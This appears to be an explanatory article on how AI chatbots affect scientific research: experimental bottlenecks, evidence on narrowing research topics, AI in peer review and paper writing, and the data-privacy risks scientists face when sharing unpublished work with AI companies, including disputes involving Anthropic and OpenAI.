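Even if AI saves researchers as much time as they believe, science as a whole may gain much less, because a research project can't move faster than its slowest step. ChatGPT helps mostly with desk work, so free accounts will probably do the most for discovery in fields where desk work takes up most of the time.

Suppose a chemist's project takes 50 weeks, with 20 weeks of reading, coding and writing and 30 weeks in the laboratory. If AI halves the desk work, which is 40% of the project, the whole project takes 40 weeks, or 20% less. Even if AI did the desk work instantly, the project would still take 30 weeks. In general, if desk work is a share *p* of the project and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the project gets shorter by

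*p* × (1 − 1/*s*)

With the pilot participants' own estimate of 1.9 for *s*, the chemist would save 19%.

The chemist could use the free weeks to start another project, but if the group's one instrument is already busy all year, the group will finish the same number of experiments and have more ideas waiting. Liao and colleagues acknowledged in their study of the pilot that faster work on some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

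### More hypotheses than scientists can test

There is some evidence that this is already happening. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, combined about 15 million anonymized interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Only about 360,000 of the interactions probably concerned real research, according to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026).

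About three-quarters of the scientists said AI saved them time. They saved nearly seven hours a week and put almost 30% of that time into producing more research, about 20% into experiments and data collection, and about 20% into harder problems.

Some of the time saved went into checking AI output. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quoted Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

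About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. When asked what held them back most, 24% named physical experiments and data collection, the most common answer. That share was 30% in the physical sciences and engineering.

These figures are based on scientists' impressions rather than a count of hypotheses. The respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent AI users. Most respondents did not report a growing backlog.

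A backlog can even be useful if scientists can tell which ideas are most promising. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and has 100 to choose from, ten of which are correct. If it picks at random, it will find one correct hypothesis on average. If it ranks them well enough that 30% of its picks are correct, it will find three. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he was optimistic about AI helping with this ranking. He also said that his team had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, so it is unclear whether scientists' backlogs contain many good ideas or mostly plausible ones that will fail.

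### Why mathematics moves faster than biology

The bottleneck depends on how hard it is to check an answer. Zitnik (2026) pointed out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check candidate solutions in mathematics almost for free, so it makes sense to generate huge numbers of them. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and may give only a partial answer. A model can suggest a thousand drug molecules in an afternoon, but somebody has to make each one and test it on living cells.

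Robots can do some of this work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are still limited mostly to certain chemistry experiments and can be prohibitively expensive. He also said that work with animals is much harder to automate.

Standardized work can become much cheaper, though. In July 2026, the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory where AI designs proteins and machines make and test them, DeepTech深科技 reported. The laboratory aims to produce and study more than 300,000 proteins in four years. If the grant covered all the costs, each protein would cost about $67. Anthropic has built its own biology laboratory, which suggests AI companies see experiments as a constraint too.

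### The study that found a narrower range of topics

A separate worry is that AI may lead scientists to work on the same questions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence, and an updated version has since appeared in Nature. The study analyzed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

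To measure breadth, the researchers had another model turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. Papers on similar subjects have similar coordinates. The researchers then took a random sample of 1,000 papers, calculated the center *c* as the average of all their positions, and measured the distance to the paper farthest from it:

breadth = the largest value of ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

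Here *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They did this 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for other papers. The median breadth was 4.63% smaller for AI papers.

This measure depends on the most unusual paper in each sample, so it reveals little about the typical paper. Repeating the sampling makes the result less dependent on chance, and a second measure, of how evenly papers were spread across topics, also showed narrowing. The narrowing appeared in more than 70% of the 200-odd subfields. Some of it may come from shared vocabulary, because papers that use neural networks describe their methods in similar words even when their questions differ.

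The result also does not show that science as a whole has become narrower, because it only compares AI papers with other papers. More AI papers on similar subjects would narrow science only if scientists wrote them instead of papers on less popular subjects. That could happen as AI spreads, because researchers used it more often on topics with plenty of data, and this tendency grew stronger with each generation of AI.

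Hao and colleagues also found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not. Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) described this as AI "supercharging" productivity, but productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, those who adopted AI in their third year were publishing only 9.61% more papers by their tenth year than those who did not. This comparison is a much better measure of AI's effect on a scientist's output, though even matched scientists may differ in ambition or funding.

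### Whether the study covers chatbots

The study covers chatbot use only when a paper's title or abstract mentions a language model as part of the research. A biologist who uses ChatGPT to read papers, fix code or polish a manuscript would normally count as someone who doesn't use AI. Those are the most common uses in the pilot, so the study would have missed most of what participants do.

Most of its data also predate ChatGPT. The researchers repeated the main analyses on 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and got consistent results, but called this evidence preliminary. Many of the supposedly non-AI papers from those years probably had help from a chatbot. Liang (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers, and up to 9% of papers in mathematics and the Nature journals. The study also leaves out mathematics, computer science and engineering,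 three of the program's seven fields.

### Bik's concern about ideas

More than two-thirds of pilot participants used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, warned that this could concentrate research on the same popular topics, 许 reported. Scientists in different countries who ask the same model what to study next may get similar answers without knowing it.

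How much ChatGPT could narrow the range of questions researchers study depends on how many of them follow its suggestions. Suppose 100 laboratories each choose at random from 1,000 possible questions. They will study about 95 different ones. If they all choose from a list of 20 that ChatGPT suggests, they will study at most 20. But if only 23 laboratories use the list and the rest choose at random from all 1,000, the total is nearly 90.

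The pilot looks more like the last case, since scientists asked ChatGPT to propose questions in only about 23% of their messages about ideas. A model can also reduce convergence if a scientist asks which questions others have neglected, or describes an odd result from their lab that the model had no access to.

In Google's survey, more than 60% of scientists said AI had broadened their research or made it more ambitious, but nearly half said it encouraged them to choose safer projects. Fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky, unfamiliar ones. These answers can be consistent. For example, a cell biologist might broaden their work by borrowing a method from physics, then apply it to a well-studied protein because the data are already available.

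### Evidence that AI opens new questions

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that AI papers scored higher than average on two measures of novelty and received more citations in both the short and long term. The benefit depended heavily on how scientists used AI. Papers in which they adapted it to the problems of their own field did especially well on one of the novelty measures and on citations.

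This does not contradict Hao and colleagues, because papers can each be original and still cluster around the same topics. For example, ten teams might each invent a new way to predict protein structures.

Some of Hao and colleagues' results are also more encouraging than their headline finding. Papers that cited an AI paper covered a range of topics 3.46% wider than those that cited other papers. Across subfields, breadth had almost no relationship with how often scientists cited the work or how much it disrupted earlier research. The researchers took this to mean that variety does no harm, but it also means they did not show that a 4.63% loss of breadth is harmful.

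*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes the more ambitious argument that AI can help with problems that have far more possible answers than people could examine, such as which combinations of genes interact in a disease or which of many competing theories of gravity is correct. AI can generate candidates, compare them with existing data and suggest experiments to separate the best ones. The argument is most convincing where good data already exist. Where they don't, AI will add to the backlog of untested candidates until someone collects the data.

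### AI in peer review

More than a quarter of pilot participants used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. Bik found this somewhat worrying because many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review, in which experts check a manuscript before a journal publishes it. Some of those participants may have been checking their own drafts, which is usually harmless. Outside the pilot, more than half of roughly 1,600 academics surveyed said they had used AI in peer review, according to Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*.

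AI can help a reviewer catch a wrong sample size or a missing control, but there is a danger that reviewers will let it replace their own judgment. If the author and the reviewer both rely on the same model, it may miss the same errors in review that it missed while helping to write the paper.

By March 2025, Elsevier had banned generative AI in peer review, while Wiley and Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it, according to DailyAI's *AI stirs up trouble in the science peer review process* (2025). Even publishers that allow some use may forbid reviewers to upload unpublished manuscripts to an outside chatbot. A participant could therefore follow OpenAI's terms and still break a journal's rules.

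Funders have their own rules. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyze grant applications or write critiques. Such policies change often, so it's safest to check the current one before accepting a review.

### Undisclosed help with writing

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told Nature that scientists use AI in writing far more often than they admit. Most journals allow it if authors declare it, he said, but few authors do. According to Natural Selections' *ChatGPT is Changing the Way We Do Science*, Springer Nature does not accept a language model as an author and says that authors should mention its use in the methods section.

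Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI writing tools, though 70% of journals had clear rules on the subject. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported that only one in 40 papers suspected of using such tools disclosed it, which implies roughly 3,000 suspected papers. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so some of those authors may have had nothing to disclose, but false alarms would have to be extremely common to explain all of the undisclosed cases.

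Some authors may fear that disclosing AI use will make readers think less of their work, and others may not know what to disclose. In a Nature survey of more than 5,000 researchers, most accepted AI for editing or translation, but many were unsure which uses they had to disclose, according to Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing*. A rule that treats using AI to correct punctuation the same as having it write a paragraph gives honest authors little guidance.

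AI writing help can make science fairer. *Scientists Increasingly Using AI to Help Write Papers* notes that AI can translate papers and help authors who are not fluent in English, but also that models invent facts, which can then enter the scientific record. Disclosure is most useful when it shows readers where to look for such errors. Saha and colleagues' account of their proof is a good model because it explains what they asked ChatGPT to do and how they checked the result. Keeping notes as they go would help participants write something similar.

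### What 200,000 accounts could change

The program's effect on science will probably be smaller than its size suggests, because many participants used AI before they joined. It could still help a lot in mathematics, theoretical physics and computational biology, where an agent can do much of the work and the checking. In experimental fields, the accounts would help most if scientists used them to choose and design better experiments. Northwestern's $20 million protein laboratory directly addresses the shortage of experiments, and it costs a little over half the $36 million list value of the November accounts.

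More papers would also mean more work for reviewers. Suppose the 200,000 participants normally submit one paper each per year, and the program raises that by 10%. Journals would get 20,000 more manuscripts. With two reviews per manuscript and six hours per review, reviewing them would take 240,000 hours. If the program saved each participant one hour a week, together they would save that much time in less than two weeks.

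Scientists would therefore have enough time for the extra reviewing, but they may not use it that way. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* argues that academic careers reward speed and volume, which makes AI attractive regardless of its effect on the quality of the work. A scientist who uses a free afternoon to repeat a doubtful analysis may improve science more than one who starts another paper, but will have fewer publications.

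AI could help or hurt doctoral students. Hao and colleagues found that teams on papers that used AI had an average of two junior scientists, compared with nearly three on other papers. If professors use agents for the coding and analysis that students used to do, fewer students may get the chance to learn those skills. But junior scientists who used AI were more likely to become project leaders, and did so about 1.4 years sooner. Students are more likely to benefit if their supervisor gives them the spare ChatGPT seats.

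OpenAI's August lottery could help show whether access narrows research. Independent researchers could apply Hao and colleagues' measure to equal numbers of papers by winning and losing teams. If the winners' papers were closer together than the losers', Bik's concern would have much stronger support.

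## What OpenAI may do with participants' data and unpublished work

By default, OpenAI does not train its models on what participants type or upload. It can still store that material, monitor it for misuse and study how people use ChatGPT. Participants are fairly well protected against training, the use many of them fear most, but they have to trust OpenAI not to use their unpublished ideas in other ways.

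### Training, studying, publishing and storing

Scientists worry about training because a model trained on an unpublished draft might later help someone else reach the same result. OpenAI's promise not to train on data by default covers applications as well as accounts, which matters because applicants have to describe their research. Thousands did so in the summer without getting a place in the first draw. An applicant can describe a project in general terms without revealing its central idea.

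On its help page for the program, OpenAI reserves the right to study how participants use ChatGPT, including by combining their data with public data. For example, it could compare participants' messages with the papers they later publish to see whether heavy users publish more, but it would need to know whose messages they were. The pilot study's researchers did not read any messages, but OpenAI does not promise the same for future studies.

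If OpenAI publishes findings, it will report them only in aggregate, de-identified form. This keeps participants' names and messages out of the published study, but it does not limit what OpenAI's staff may learn while preparing it. Removing names also protects participants' identities more than their unpublished ideas. If a message describes a new pattern in viral DNA, anyone who reads it learns about the pattern, even with the sender's name removed.

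OpenAI's general privacy policy covers storage and monitoring. In the May version of its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI said it would keep conversations until the user deleted them, then remove them from its systems within 30 days. It could keep them longer for security, safety or legal reasons, such as a subpoena. It could also monitor any content for fraud or misuse, and use de-identified data to "conduct research," a phrase it did not define. OpenAI replaced this version on September 10. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the new one still allows OpenAI to use personal data for research, and for training unless the user opts out.

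It is less clear how this policy fits with the "business-grade" privacy that OpenAI promised when it launched the program. The May version of the policy excluded content that OpenAI processes for business customers, because their contracts set the rules instead. The free accounts may have a business product's security features without a business contract. Participants with sensitive work may want to ask OpenAI which terms apply.

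### What "by default" leaves open

OpenAI promises only that it won't train on participants' data by default, so participants could still allow it. ChatGPT has a setting for this called "Improve the model for everyone". Brigham Young University tells its users that switching on training lets OpenAI read their conversations and gives it access to any data they share, however sensitive. OpenAI does not explain on the program's help page whether research workspaces include this setting, or whether one member could switch it on for the whole team.

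Clicking a feedback button may also share the chat with OpenAI, as the University of British Columbia warned in advice on an older version of ChatGPT. The program invites feedback from researchers, so a participant could easily include an unpublished result in a bug report. Reproducing the bug with made-up data avoids this.

The easiest mistake may be to work in the wrong account. OpenAI trains on chats in ordinary Plus and Pro accounts unless the user opts out, according to BAA Atlas' *Does ChatGPT train on your data?* A participant who also has a personal account could paste a manuscript there, where the default is the opposite of the program's. The same could happen when the free year ends and a researcher starts paying for Plus. Participants can check the training setting in each account in a minute.

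Connectors need similar care, because a participant who connects a cloud drive to find one spreadsheet may also give ChatGPT access to a partner's confidential files in the same drive. Outside services handle any information they receive under their own terms.

Deleting a file afterward is a weaker safeguard than never uploading it. Staff at the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven put more than 1,000 documents into public AI websites, including ChatGPT, in a single month. The council asked OpenAI to delete the files, but as of June 2026 the company had not confirmed that it had, according to Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*

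### Data that should stay out of the workspace

The University of Oklahoma tells its researchers not to put protected health information in the workspace, because the service does not comply with HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. This limits some of the medical research OpenAI has promoted. A team looking for tuberculosis drug targets could use the workspace for published genetic data but would need another system for identifiable patient records.

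Grant applications under review belong to other people, who have usually shared them in confidence. The British research funder Wellcome and some other funders forbid reviewers to upload them to AI models, according to 科学网's *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (2026). Although OpenAI promises not to train on the text, a reviewer who uploads an application would still be passing it to a company the applicant didn't choose.

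Data from an industrial partner raise the same problem. The University of British Columbia's advice listed research of a "non-personal, non-proprietary nature" as an example of information that would do little harm if made public. A drug company's unpublished compounds would not fit that description. A researcher needs to check whether the agreement with the partner allows its data to be uploaded before doing so.

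Export controls restrict who may receive certain technical information, and in which countries. The program's help page does not mention these controls. OpenAI's May privacy policy allowed it to process personal data in the United States and in other countries where it, its affiliates or its suppliers operate. An engineer working on controlled satellite technology, for example, should therefore keep data about that technology out of ChatGPT unless the university's export control office approves.

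Several sets of rules can apply to one dataset. The Institute for Research Software's *GenAI and Data Governance for Researchers* lists institutional, funder and journal policies among those that researchers need to consider.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

A dispute involving Anthropic shows how hard it is to settle whether a company has used a scientist's unpublished work. On September 23, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA data and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026)

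One of these systems combined a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the new system ART, but nobody knows what it does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings. But it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Mestre also kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding."

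Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the team's information to train later models, but acknowledged that he could not prove it. He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. That is compatible with Mestre's account, because his team had published nothing. Anthropic also said that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. If both statements are true, they rule out the two obvious routes from Mestre's chats to the discovery.

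### What outsiders could verify

Mestre could release dated drafts to show that his team noticed the repeats first, but the drafts would not show whether Anthropic had used them. To test whether it had, an independent auditor could search Claude's training data for distinctive sentences from the drafts, check who had opened Mestre's chats, and read the instructions that Anthropic gave the agents. Anthropic holds those records, and no outsider has reported checking them.

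Without such an audit, the strength of Mestre's suspicion depends on how likely Claude was to find the pattern unaided. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that the chats influenced the search, and that Claude had a 90% chance of finding the pattern if they did. The match raises that 2% to about 3.5% if Claude had a 50% chance of finding the pattern unaided, and to about 65% if it had a 1% chance.

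The pattern was probably not extremely hard to find. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and the bioengineer Seth Shipman told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems." The agents were also searching systematically for unusual arrangements of genes. An independent discovery therefore seems more likely than a leak, though Anthropic has not released the evidence that could rule out a leak.

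Anthropic's technical report partly supports Mestre's explanation. Bot Mutiny reported that the agents ran the search without human intervention, but that Anthropic's scientists directed the analysis that followed. This affects how much of the discovery can be credited to Claude, but it does not suggest that anyone had read Mestre's chats.

### When the provider also does research

OpenAI has faced a similar question about its own tools. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent a year working on the Navier–Stokes problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) reports that they used Codex extensively. On September 7, Buckmaster announced their progress. The next day, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the problem.

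Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI could have trained a model on what the two had entered. OpenAI denied it and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the results before they were public. As in Mestre's case, OpenAI investigated itself, and outsiders have only its account of the findings.

Both cases show a conflict of interest, though neither shows that a company stole an idea. A company that does its own research can benefit from knowing what other scientists are working on, and scientists who use its products give it that information every day. Even a hint that a particular approach works could save a competitor months of work.

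The conflict at OpenAI is probably sharpest for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, because the company already uses its internal models to compete with them for results. At Anthropic, the conflict extends to biology. R&D World reported that Anthropic planned its own drug discovery program while selling Claude Science, a research product, to drug companies. The program was meant to target neglected diseases that those companies would not pursue, which reduces direct competition.

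A company can limit the conflict with internal barriers, such as keeping customers' chats away from its scientists and recording every time an employee opens one. These barriers are harder to set up when the same people do several jobs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the team cannot see chats, but the barrier has to keep customers' data out of both the training and the experiments.

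Scientists also lack the protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer, because nothing like professional secrecy governs consumer chatbots, according to the privacy association IAPP. In September, Nature called for independent verification of AI companies' scientific results, more openness about their methods and proper credit for earlier work, 科学网 reported. Regular outside audits of access records would address the specific worry about chats, but OpenAI does not mention any on the program's help page.

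Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Resolution, expects more such collisions even without data leaks. He argued that increasingly capable agents can keep beating scientists to answers using public knowledge alone. If he is right, a match between a company's result and a scientist's draft will become weaker evidence of a leak, and keeping ideas out of ChatGPT will not stop a model from finding them.

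### Free accounts, university contracts and local models

Participants can reduce the risk by choosing where they do sensitive work. The table compares a free account that a researcher sets up alone, access through a university, and an open-weight model that a laboratory runs on its own computer.

| | Account set up by the researcher | Access through a university | Model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
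| Who sets the terms | OpenAI | OpenAI and the university, by contract | The laboratory |
| Training on the data | Not by default | Not by default | Only if the laboratory does it |
| Who might see the work | OpenAI, and possibly whoever runs the workspace | OpenAI, and university staff under its rules | People with access to the computer |
| Can the user check? | Hardly at all | Only as far as the contract allows | Yes, including by disconnecting it from the internet |
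| Main drawback | No bargaining power | Protection varies by campus | A weaker model, and security is up to the laboratory |

A university can negotiate stricter rules and has lawyers to enforce them. Duke University tells students that its agreement protects their work in ChatGPT Edu and that faculty cannot see their conversations, but other campuses may have different rules. Under OpenAI's May privacy policy, administrators of business accounts could access members' content, so a doctoral student may want to ask who can read chats in the team's workspace. OpenAI still holds the data under a university contract, and the contract does not by itself let the university see what internal barriers the company has in place.

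Of the three options, only a local model keeps the work away from AI companies altogether. It has to run on the laboratory's own machine, because using an open-weight model through a hosting service sends the data to that service. Web search can also reveal an idea through the search terms. A small local model with no internet connection may be good enough for editing a confidential draft, which takes less ability than proving a theorem.

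Some scientists now keep part of their work out of these tools or avoid them. Sandra Laurentino, a reproductive biologist at the University of Münster, uses AI only to check code for errors, and first replaces variable and parameter names with generic labels, 科学网 reported. Samuel Mehr, who studies the psychology of hearing at the University of Auckland, forbids students in his lab from uploading protected information to commercial models and advises them not to use the models at any stage of research.

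Laurentino's method keeps much of ChatGPT's value, especially for coding, where pilot participants reported the largest time savings. It works less well for developing ideas, because ChatGPT cannot criticize a hypothesis without seeing it. Researchers who want that help have to decide how much they would lose if someone else published the idea first, which could range from very little for a routine analysis to several years' work for the central result of a doctoral thesis.
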